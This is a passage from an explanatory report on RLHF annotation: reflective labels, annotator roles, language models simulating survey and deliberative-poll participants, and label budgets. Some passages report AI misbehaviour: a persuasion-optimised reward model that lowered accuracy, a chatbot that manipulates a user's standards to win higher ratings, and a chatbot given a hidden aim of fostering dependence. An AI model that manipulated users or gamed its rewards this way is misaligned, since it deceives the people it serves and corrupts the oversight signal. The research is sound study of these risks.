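Hewitt and colleagues recommend using their benchmark to monitor chatbots but warn against training a chatbot to do well on it. A chatbot could produce the same changes as a poll by different means. It could also have a better influence than the poll, for example by offering information that the briefing left out, and training would then penalize it for the difference. The researchers recommend investigating large differences one at a time and worrying most about those that benefit the company that made the chatbot.

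The UK study shows the risk of turning a measure of opinion change into a target. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For the open models they tested, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The reward neither favoured nor discouraged false claims. A chatbot rewarded for moving people towards the results of old polls could likewise use half-truths.

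Training can create a deeper problem if the AI can change the standards by which people judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes this mathematically. The usual model of an AI that chooses actions has a single reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores action a when it takes the world from state s to state s′. The paper instead uses a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently values. The same person can then score the same action differently at different times, and the AI's actions can change θ.

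Suppose a user rates gentle advice 6 out of 10 and blunt advice 4. A chatbot could spend a few weeks praising bluntness, after which she would rate blunt advice 9.

| What the chatbot does | Score by her original standards | Score by the standards she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her standards alone and gives gentle advice | 6 | 6 |
| Changes her standards and gives blunt advice | 4 | 9 |

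A chatbot trained on her later ratings would learn to change her standards. Using her original standards would prevent this, but would also ignore anything she had learned. If she came to prefer blunt advice because gentle advice had repeatedly failed her, the 9 is the better judgment. The numbers in the table are the same whether she learned from experience or the chatbot changed her standards, so the choice between the columns depends on why she changed. The paper compares eight definitions of AI alignment with such a person. Each can either permit undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical.

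In ordinary annotation, a person typically reads two answers and moves on, so the chatbot has limited opportunity to influence their judgment. The risk is greater when a company collects ratings from people who have used its chatbot for weeks, or has the chatbot help raters reflect before they rate it. The company could then reward the chatbot for influencing raters, even though reflection was supposed to correct for that influence.

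### What is the annotator for?

Whether a changed label is better also depends on whose judgment the company wanted. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence, or exercise their own authority as representatives of the public. Evidence about a fact needs a different test from evidence about what a community thinks. The examples in the table are Coyne's.

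| The annotator's role | Example | Reflection improves the label if… |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | it brings the label closer to what the designers would choose |
| Give evidence of a fact | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | it makes the label more accurate |
| Give evidence of a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat swear words from a popular song? | it brings the label closer to what the community thinks |
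| Exercise authority | Should a chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | the annotators remain representative and make the decision themselves |

If annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, the company is entitled to persuade them, and a training session that wins them over to its guidelines has succeeded, whatever they thought before. If they are there to provide evidence about a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, it hardly matters whether they worked out the answer themselves or simply believed a critique, as long as the label is correct and critiques will also be right in future cases.

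Reflection can make labels worse evidence of a community's views. Suppose 70% of a community finds a word offensive. Annotators from that community spend an hour reading about the word's history, and afterwards only 50% of them find it offensive. Their labels may show what the community would think after the same reading, but they no longer describe its current views, which are the ones a chatbot will encounter when it talks to people.

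If annotators' judgments count because they have the authority to decide for the public, the procedure matters most. A jury that reaches the right verdict because someone misled it has still not decided the case properly, and the same is true of annotators. The order and endorsement tests are the most useful in this case because they help to show whether the decision was the annotators' own. Agreement between annotators is much less informative, since we should expect representatives of a divided public to disagree. Coyne argues that a company undermines annotators' authority if it selects them for agreeing with its designers, trains them on the designers' worked examples or overrules them when they differ.

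A single preference label can mix several of these roles, so Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions. In the example of the colleague who took credit, a company could ask a factual question, such as whether answer B describes the employer's complaints procedure correctly, and a question about community opinion, such as whether most people would find answer A's tone too aggressive. Whether getting the credit is worth risking a friendship has no independent answer, so either the designers or representatives of the public have to decide. Somebody must also decide how much each question counts, and the company has to choose among the same roles for that decision.

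Coyne warns that a company can pass off its own decisions as the public's and so appear less responsible for any harm. Reflective procedures give companies more opportunities to do this than quick labels do. A company that writes the arguments for both sides, chooses their order and excludes annotators who remain unconvinced has largely made the decision itself, even if every label came from a member of the public who thought about it for an hour.

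## Can language models stand in for people's reflection?

A company could ask a language model what annotators would say after reflecting, instead of paying them to reflect. The company would describe an annotator to the model, show it the two pieces of advice about the colleague who took credit for the user's work, and ask which one she would prefer after an hour's discussion. A model told to answer as a particular kind of person, or as a particular survey respondent, is called a simulated participant.

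A model could reproduce the opinions people start with, predict how those opinions change, or produce arguments for real people to consider. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others. For example, a model's training data may be enough for it to reproduce what most Republicans think about immigration, but not to predict which arguments would change their minds.

### Reproducing first opinions

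The most encouraging results concern first opinions. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes an experiment by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a model answer a long-running national survey as each of them. The simulated participants matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The figure was about 70% for models given only people's demographics. These scores are relative to people's own consistency, so if a person repeats 80% of their answers, a score of 85% means the model gets 68% right.

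Models can also predict survey answers well without interviews. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a small model that was right 84.3% of the time when predicting which of two groups was more favourable. On questions left out of its training, its predicted spread of answers was 12% closer to the real spread than a statistical model's. However, those questions came from the same families of surveys as its training data.

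Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, which tested six models on South Korean policy questions. They gave each model 640 profiles of fictional Koreans and asked it to choose between two positions on each of eight questions, such as whether to favor stricter environmental penalties or voluntary efforts. The share choosing a position differed from the share in two national surveys by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

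OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study, was off by 31 points. All of its simulated participants wanted the government to promote flexible work for parents rather than raise parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another, GPT-6-sol got the direction right in 49, got it wrong in 51 and produced a tie in 10.

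The simulated participants were also too alike. On the original questionnaire, which asked for a first and second choice from a longer list, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two of GPT-6-sol's simulated participants. Adding age, sex, education and region to the instructions reduced the average error from 39 points to 30, but adding a full invented biography left it at 31. An invented biography may be less useful than a real two-hour interview because it contains nothing a real person said.

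In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two cheap checks that can expose a bad simulation before anyone pays for a survey. Their example is rating how harmful a false claim would be to particular groups. In the first check, if a model's simulated men give a claim an average of 3 and its simulated women give it 5, its simulated "average person" should give it a rating somewhere in between. The second check is whether the model's groups differ where a knowledgeable person would expect them to. None of the nine models tested passed both checks in full, even after fine-tuning (further training on examples).

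An earlier version of the paper, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), gives examples of the failures. The men and women simulated by GPT-3.5 disagreed about claims as harmless as "A circle is round", while those simulated by GPT-4 hardly disagreed even about abortion. Some failures of the first check are less clear-cut, because several instructions asked for a "neutral" opinion, and a neutral person's view needn't lie between those of men and women. A model could pass both checks and still be wrong about what people think.

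### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

In 2017 the organisers of a South Korean deliberative poll asked a panel whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They surveyed the panel before giving it any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberative session. Among panellists who chose a side, support for resuming was 57.0% in the first survey, 59.3% in the second and 59.2% in the third.

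Although these figures stayed nearly constant, the undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% at first to 3.3% at the end. Across the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%.

Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated participants from the records of real people who had answered the first survey, choosing records that matched the panel's mix of initial opinions, sex and age. They gave the model each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion. The simulated participants chose a side, read a short summary of each side's arguments, chose again, and debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table shows support for resuming among those who chose a side. The last column gives the result when the simulated participants spoke without hearing anyone else.

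| | Before information | After information | After debate | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

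All six debates ended with a majority for halting construction, but the real panel favoured resuming. If the two positions were chatbot answers, a reward model trained on the panel's final judgments would score resuming 0.37 higher than halting, while one trained on GPT-6-sol's final judgments would score it 0.23 lower.

The models did better at comparing groups. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points before receiving information, the models correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons. The models were given each person's party, which may have helped, since the fictional profiles in the other test didn't include it.

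Part of the later mismatch may come from the materials. The summaries gave each side only a short paragraph, and the researchers wrote them for this experiment. The real panel also questioned experts and had moderators. These differences can't explain the errors before anyone had read anything, when the models' figures already ranged from 29% to 89%.

When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming, so the gap between their answers and the panel's wasn't simply due to missing information about the poll. Giving the reactors a fictional name, to hide which poll it was, brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

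Jang and colleagues also ran a version that allowed people to be undecided. They measured error as the share of people who would have to change their answer for the simulated result to match the real one. After the debate, the models' errors were between 13% and 29%. By this measure, every model did better than a forecast that nobody would change their mind, which has an error of about 33%. But assuming that the undecided would split in the same proportions as everyone else gives an error of only about 4%.

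### Changing their minds without a discussion

The last column of the table comes from a control that Jang and colleagues call a sealed monologue. Each simulated participant speaks for three rounds as usual but sees only its own earlier statements. The changes of opinion should mostly disappear in this control if they are caused by hearing other participants' arguments.

The debates and the monologues mostly ended with similar results. On Shin-Kori, their final results differed by at most nine points. Jang and colleagues also ran debates on the eight policy questions, with three participants starting on each side. Across the six models, 41% to 50% of participants changed sides in the debates and 39% to 44% in the monologues. In five models, the average number on each side at the end differed by less than half a person out of six. Discussion had some effect on individual groups, but much of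 the movement would have happened without it.

The control shows that a company can't treat a change of opinion during a simulated debate as evidence that the arguments caused it. The simulation may still be realistic, since real people also change their minds while thinking alone, and most of the opinion change in real deliberative polls also occurs in control groups that don't deliberate.

The simulated participants' own earlier statements mattered much more. When the instructions for the first round included one line restating a participant's starting position, the share changing sides fell from about half to almost none with GPT-6-sol, and to between 1% and 27% with the other models. Jang and colleagues then gave each simulated Shin-Kori participant an argument against its position and varied only the source it was attributed to. With GPT-6-sol, 93% switched when the argument was presented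 as their own previous statement, 75% when it had no source, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In every model, fewer participants switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source.

Conversation quality wasn't a useful warning sign. AI judges scored the monologues at least as high as the debates on justifying opinions and showing respect. Debates in which nobody changed sides also scored at least as well as ordinary ones on most measures. A company that checked its simulation by reading the transcripts would probably find them convincing.

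### Simulating America in One Room

A deliberative poll can also test for changes in hostility. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) simulated the 526 participants in America in One Room, a deliberative poll held over a weekend in Dallas in 2019. They gave each model 13 facts about a participant, such as age, state, income and party, and asked it the poll's questions before and after a balanced briefing.

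Five of the questions were about people in the opposing party, such as whether they know enough or think clearly. The real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a 0–10 scale. The table compares that shift with the models' forecasts, and the final column shows how far off each forecast was.

| | Simulated participants | Change in hostility | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | – | −0.21 | – |
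| Forecast of no change | – | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 | 1.21 |

GPT-5.1's simulated participants became more hostile. Three models got the direction right but exaggerated the change by a factor of five to seven, and DeepSeek's simulated participants barely changed. None of the models predicted the change better than a forecast of no change.

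Wali and Tayyab attribute the errors to what they call self-sycophancy, in which a model follows its stereotype of the person it is simulating instead of reasoning from the briefing. When they named the parties, GPT-5.1's simulated partisans became more critical of the other party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09). Gemini's became less critical of the other party (−0.34) and more critical of their own (+0.42).

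The original questions referred only to "those people". The participants in Dallas understood from context whom this meant, but a model that sees one question at a time may not. Naming the parties may also have fixed this problem. With the party named, Gemini's shift was fairly close to the human one, so some of the original error could have come from misunderstanding the questions.

Another check raises doubts about what the briefings did. When Wali and Tayyab replaced them with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. These articles therefore had more than three times the effect on simulated participants that a weekend of deliberation had on real ones. Simulations, like experiments on people, need a control group that reads something irrelevant.

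The comparison with Dallas is also unequal because the people deliberated all weekend while the models only read. In an exploratory version with several simulated participants, GPT-5.1's error shrank, with hostility rising by only 0.17 points. Gemini's exaggeration, however, grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human shift. All five models now have successors, which may do better. The more recent models in the Shin-Kori test still failed, though Jang and colleagues had switched off their step-by-step reasoning.

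### Does a model that reasons longer resemble a person who waits?

More reasoning by models doesn't seem to reproduce the effect of a delay on people. Nunes and colleagues tested models on the rule cases where people had followed a sign's wording more closely after a forced wait. Earlier in their research, four models' average judgments of rule cases had a median correlation of about 0.91 with people's, so models could predict people's ordinary answers well.

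Nunes and colleagues then tested five reasoning models at low, medium and high effort. Effort made no detectable difference for three of them, including GPT-5.5. For Claude Sonnet 5, breaking a rule's wording raised the share of answers that called the case a violation by 79 percentage points at low effort but only 69 at high effort, whereas a delay had strengthened this effect in people. The fifth model, GPT-OSS, became less likely to call a case a violation when it reasoned more.

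Telling a model that it had 4 seconds to answer, or that it had to reflect for 15, sometimes changed its answers even though its actual time didn't change. Two newer models shifted as people had, while two others gave more weight to a rule's purpose when told to reflect, which people had not done. The human results had been public since 2023, so some models may have been repeating them rather than predicting them. A company that wants reflective labels can't assume that raising a model's reasoning effort will produce them, even if the extra reasoning improves the answers.

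### Predicting one person's change of mind

Because people in deliberative polls trade places, as Goyal and colleagues found, a test should also score predictions one person at a time.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict how a conversation changes a person's belief. They studied 1,035 people who had asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Four models received the transcript and the person's initial belief on a 0–100 scale, then predicted the person's belief after the conversation. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46.

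The correlation makes the predictions look better than they were, because Shen and colleagues subtracted the same initial rating to calculate both the predicted and the real change. Someone who starts at 95 can move down a long way but hardly up, so a model that predicted a final rating of 50 for everybody would probably show some correlation too.

The size of the errors is more informative. The models missed people's final beliefs by an average of 14.3 to 16.6 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by nearly 16 points, the average amount people's beliefs moved. GPT-4o's error was about 9% smaller than that, and the other models' errors were about the same or slightly larger. Adding people's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently help. All four models are now old, so newer ones might do better.

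In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded people's beliefs after each message in a conversation with GPT-5, which was trying to change their minds. About half the people barely changed their beliefs. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted partway back toward their original views.

Simulated participants responded to much weaker persuasion. One participant's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet started at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5's arguments did not change it, but a program that only repeated "This proposition is false" raised it to 0.92, contrary to the message. A chatbot trained to persuade such participants could learn strategies that would never work on people.

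Moore and colleagues built an alternative that stores a person's related beliefs as a network of probabilities. It breaks each message into separate claims and uses each claim to adjust the relevant beliefs. These beliefs changed less in response to repetition alone than to GPT-5's arguments, and an AI judge rated the system's conversations about as human-like as real ones.

But it was hardly better at predicting particular people. In a small test of one proposition with 76 people, its average error was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for an ordinary simulated participant and 0.151 when another person with similar starting beliefs was used as the forecast. These results slightly favour both kinds of simulation, but Moore and colleagues treat them as a pilot, and they didn't compare either simulation with a forecast of no change.

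### Filling in for someone in a discussion

Models do better when they have the person's own words and a narrower task. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used data from groups of three to five people in the UK who wrote opinions on political questions. An AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on, each person wrote a critique, and the mediator revised the draft. The researchers trained models on critiques from 1,828 people, then had the models write critiques on behalf of 462 people who were not in the training data, using each person's written opinion.

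One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger trained model wrote that the tax "should not be so severe as to make people leave the country". When trained models replaced the critiques of everyone in a group, the predicted approval of the revised statement fell little or not at all, whereas untrained models lowered it noticeably.

This is the strongest result in favour of simulating part of a deliberation, and it was rightly tested on new people. But the model only had to react to a draft consistently with an opinion the person had already written, so it didn't have to predict a change of mind. Another model, not the people themselves, estimated how much they would approve of each statement. Unusual critiques also tend to have little effect on the mediator's output, which makes it easier to replace one person's critique without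 changing the result.

### Giving people something to think about

A model that can't predict people's reflective judgments may still help people reach them. In the simulated policy debates, GPT-6-sol's participants gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first statement and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to find arguments for people to examine. For example, an annotator who has thought only about getting credit for the work might read that a public confrontation could embarrass the manager as well as the colleague. She can judge whether that matters, so the simulation doesn't have to represent the public accurately. Nobody has tested whether these debates cover the arguments real people would raise, and a model could easily omit the same ones every time.

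*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested a more direct form of help. Before a group discussion, some people reflected with an AI, some used static material, and a control group had neither. After this stage, 30.1% of the AI group had changed their rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of the static group and 17.4% of the control group. After the discussion, however, people in all three groups had moved about the same amount from their initial ratings, between 0.73 and 0.79 points. The AI may have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway. Reflecting with an AI could still be useful when a company can give each annotator a few minutes with a chatbot but can't hold group discussions. The earlier checks for persuasion would apply here too.

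*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that discussion among three small models from different companies improved their collective judgment. This is a reason to use several models when a question has a right answer, but it isn't evidence that models change their minds as people do.

### What a fair test would look like

Before replacing reflection with a model's predictions, a company should test those predictions on annotators and answer pairs the model has never seen. A random half of the annotators would label each pair, go through a specified procedure, such as reading critiques of both answers, and label it again. The other half would label each pair twice without the procedure. The model would see the first labels and the critiques, then give the probability that each person prefers answer A the second time. The critiques and results should be unpublished, so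 the model can't have learned them in training.

The usual way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0. In the earlier invented example, 60 of 100 annotators prefer A at first and 40 prefer B. Then 20 of the 60 switch to B, and 5 of the 40 switch to A.

| Forecast | Predicted share for A | Average squared error |
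|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 60% | 0.250 |
| Everyone has a 45% chance of choosing A | 45% | 0.248 |
| A 67% chance for those who chose A at first, 12.5% for those who chose B | 45% | 0.177 |

The second forecast gets the group's final share exactly right but is almost useless for predicting individuals' judgments. The third requires only a pilot study to measure how often people switch in each direction. A model would have to score below 0.177 to show some ability to predict which annotators will change their minds. If the company wants only the majority's view, it could score the predicted share instead, using many pairs because a model could get one right by luck.

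Models also shouldn't be held to a standard of perfect prediction, because people don't always repeat their own reflective judgments. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares simulated participants with real people who had done the same tasks before, so the people's own consistency provides a benchmark. A company could likewise collect annotators' reflective labels twice, a week apart, and compare how well the model and the annotators' first labels predict the second.

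Passing the test would show only that the model works for the procedure tested. A model that predicts how annotators respond to critiques may not predict how they respond to one another, and the company would need new before-and-after labels to find out.

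## Should a fixed budget buy many quick labels or fewer careful ones?

If people have to do the reflecting themselves, a company has to decide how much reflection to pay for. Half an hour of reading and thinking can cost many times as much as a glance at two answers.

### What $1,000 buys

The earlier formula for shared bias, b² + σ²/n, also gives the expected squared error of a share estimated from n independent labels. Here p is the share the labels measure, b is the difference between p and the share the company wants to know, and σ² is p(1 − p).

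Suppose the company wants to know what share of people would prefer answer A, the advice to speak up at tomorrow's meeting, after reading critiques of both answers and thinking for half an hour. Quick labels cost $1 each and careful ones cost $20. The true share who prefer A is 60% at first sight and 45% after the critiques and the half hour of thought.

With $1,000 the company can buy either 1,000 quick labels or 50 careful ones. The quick labels give an expected squared error of 0.15² + 0.24/1,000. The square root of that is a typical error of 15.1 percentage points, almost all of it from bias. The careful labels have no bias and give a typical error of 7.0 points. Quick labels are the better purchase only if reflection shifts the share by less than about 7 points.

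That threshold depends on the budget. With $100, quick labels are off by 15.8 points and five careful ones by 22.2, so quick labels are more accurate despite their bias. With $10,000, quick labels are off by 15.0 points and careful ones by 2.2, and careful labels are worth buying even if reflection shifts the share by only 3 points.

In practice, a company would spread $1,000 over many pairs of answers instead of spending it on one. The same arithmetic roughly applies if one answer in each pair urges confrontation and the other urges patience, because a reward model learns from many similar pairs. Labs spend far more than $1,000, so they should worry about bias more than a small research project should.

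### Mixing quick and careful labels

The company could also use a few careful labels to correct the quick ones. It pays 240 people $1 each for a quick label, and another 38 people $20 each to give a first reaction, go through the procedure and answer again. It then averages the 240 quick labels and adds the average change among the 38. Suppose 60% of the 240 prefer A, and 6 of the 38 move from A to B while nobody moves the other way. Support for A drops by 6/38, or about 16 percentage points, so the estimate is 60 − 16 = 44%.

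Whether this works better than 50 careful labels depends on how many people switch, even when the net shift is the same. Each person's change is −1, 0 or +1, so the expected squared error is:

0.24/240 + (switch rate − net shift²)/38

The table shows typical errors in percentage points for two patterns that both move the share from 60% to 45%.

| How the company spends $1,000 | 15% switch, all from A to B | 20% switch from A to B, 5% from B to A |
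|---|---|---|
| 1,000 quick labels | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 50 careful labels | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 240 quick labels, 38 people asked both ways | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| The same mix, with the best weighting | 5.9 | 7.0 |

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and a few trusted measurements. For averages, it is the same as the difference estimator from survey statistics. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, though bad predictions make it less precise.

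A language model's guesses about annotators' reflective judgments could therefore replace the quick labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that labelling with a model on one's own computers costs at most about a quarter of a cent per example. At that price, $20 buys 8,000 guesses and leaves $980 for 49 careful labels. If the guesses were wrong for about 15% of people, always in favour of A, the error would fall to about 5.1 points. The models in the nuclear poll were much less accurate than that, and the improvement shrinks as the guesses become less accurate.

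Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out when mixing is worthwhile. In their version, every item gets a cheap rating and a random fraction also get an expensive one. With yes-or-no labels, mixing beats buying only expensive labels if the switch rate is below:

p(1 − p) × expensive price / (expensive price + cheap price)

Here p is the reflective share. In the example this is 0.2475 × 20/21, or 23.6%. The 15% switch rate is below it and the 25% rate is above it.

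Ordinary inconsistency could push the switch rate over that limit even if reflection changed nobody's mind. In the three-day retest of chatbot comparisons, 32% of labels changed with no added reflection. Asking both questions in one sitting would probably reduce random switching, but people might repeat their first answer to look consistent, which would make the correction too small. The company could check for this by having some people give only the careful label.

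Mixing quick and careful labels is safer when the company weights the quick ones, multiplying their contribution by a number between 0 and 1 (about 0.65 in the first pattern and 0.47 in the second). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance.

But the company doesn't know the best weight beforehand, and estimating it from the same few careful labels introduces error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that with small samples the weighted method can do worse than careful labels alone. For normally distributed data and an unlimited supply of quick labels, the weighted method does better only if the correlation between quick and careful labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of careful labels. For 38 careful labels the threshold is 0.17, and the correlations in the two patterns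 are 0.74 and 0.53, so mixing would probably pass this test. But in the second pattern the weighted mix is only 0.03 points better than 50 careful labels, and the error from estimating the weight would probably cancel that gain.

### Learning slow judgments from fast ones

These methods estimate averages. A reward model has to predict judgments on new questions, and Evans and colleagues ran what seems to be the first test of whether fast judgments can help with that. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks:

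- Estimation: is one quantity smaller than another? For example, does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kg? People could not look anything up.
- Political fact-checking: is a statement by an American politician or journalist true? People could search the web.

People gave a probability that each statement was true. On the estimation task, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 seconds to revise it and a final 180 seconds to revise it again. On the political task, the limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

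The researchers then tested how well standard algorithms predicted unseen slow judgments. In one version, the algorithms could learn from all the other slow judgments. In another, the researchers hid about 97% of these to imitate a company that buys mostly fast judgments. The table shows the average squared error, where lower is better.

| Method | Politics, slow judgments available | Politics, 97% hidden | Estimation, slow judgments available | Estimation, 97% hidden |
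|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Matrix factorisation, which looks for patterns across people and questions | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network version of the same idea | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |

With nearly all the slow judgments hidden, the best methods still beat guessing by 7% on politics and 19% on estimation. With the slow judgments available, the improvements were only 10% and 29%. So the fast judgments retained a good part of what the algorithms could learn, though the algorithms couldn't learn much even with the slow ones.

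Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test, for three reasons. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. The typical person answered only five questions per task, so it was hard to tell real differences between people from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms couldn't learn from the wording which questions were hard.

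The experiment also provides little evidence about how well a person's fast judgment predicts their slow one. For 80% of the test cases, the researchers removed that fast judgment from the training data, so the algorithms had to rely mainly on other people's answers and on the person's answers to other questions.

The problem with wording would be much smaller today. A method that used the correct answers, and how people tended to respond to true and false statements, had an error of 0.112 on politics, lower than any other method. Current language models can supply many such answers. The other problems would need new data, and Evans and colleagues recommended more answers per person, tasks that reward longer research, and questions without a right answer. They tried one question of this last kind, asking researchers how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

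### More labels on the same items

A company can also buy several quick labels for each item and take a majority vote. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) analyses when this helps. If each label is independently right with probability p, the majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For example, if each label is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time.

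When a quick label is less than 50% likely to be correct, taking a majority vote lowers accuracy further. In the running example, the reflective majority prefers B, but only 40% of quick labels do. If the company counts B as correct, one quick label is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 25% of the time. The vote will nevertheless look increasingly decisive as the company buys more labels.

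When labelling errors are random, relabelling the same items can help more than labelling new ones. Sheng and colleagues took 12 existing datasets, deliberately made some labels wrong and trained simple classifiers. On a dataset of mushrooms, relabelling the same mushrooms worked better than adding new ones when 60% of the labels were correct and the classifier started with 100 examples. Adding new mushrooms worked better when 80% of the labels were correct and it started with only 50. Relabelling is more useful when labels are noisy and the classifier already has enough examples to learn from.

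*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) favours spreading votes across more items when the aim is to predict a whole panel's votes on many items. On three sets of emotion labels, a second additional vote on an item improved predictions less than half as much as the first. In all 15 simulated budgets, spreading votes across items gave better predictions than concentrating them on fewer items, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

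### Do careful labels produce better models?

A small, well-chosen dataset can be effective for training. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model called LIMA on 1,000 carefully selected requests and answers, and people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. However, the dataset consisted of examples for the model to imitate rather than preference labels.

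The closest evidence on preference labels comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The same annotators labelled three similar sets of answer pairs, each in a different way, and the researchers trained a reward model with each set. Each model's score is its average over tests of reward models.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
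| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The same, plus a strict protocol, web search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the sets could therefore explain the first gain, but the last gain is too large to be explained this way.

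Liu and colleagues' annotators started with objective, uncontroversial pairs, for which a search engine or a test run of some code can settle which answer is better. The gain may therefore come from correcting factual errors, which would make it weak evidence that careful labels help with advice on confronting a colleague. Careful labels also take more work, and the study didn't compare them with a larger number of quick labels bought for the same money.

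Liu and colleagues also found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model. They had already set aside all the pairs that people had labelled, so the result doesn't show that quick human labels are useless in bulk.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared ways of spending the same budget on labels. They used ordinary language tasks with known answers, and priced a correct label at $1 and an error-prone label from a small model at 10 cents. With $64 or less, buying only cheap labels worked best. With $256 to $512, a mix worked best, with the cheap labels used first in training. With $1,024 or more, buying only correct labels worked best.

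This agrees with the budget calculation, in which quick labels are the better choice only when money is short. But the exact amounts won't carry over. The model being trained had probably already learned many of the answers, so a few good labels were enough to bring them out. The nuclear poll gives little reason to think that models have already learned what people would conclude after deliberating.

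Delay is another drawback. Lambert explains that preference data works best when it compares answers from the current family of models, and that vendors may deliver a small contract in weekly batches over six weeks. Much of the early data may go to waste while the company and the vendor refine the instructions. If annotators need several weeks to see the consequences of advice, their labels may arrive after the company has moved on to a different model.

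### Getting more from a quick label

Software can record how long each choice took at almost no cost. Slow answers usually mean a close call rather than more reflection, but the times still help measure how strong a preference is. In the drift-diffusion model of quick choices, the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, divided by the average decision time, equals v/a, where v is the strength of the preference and a is the amount of evidence people require before choosing.

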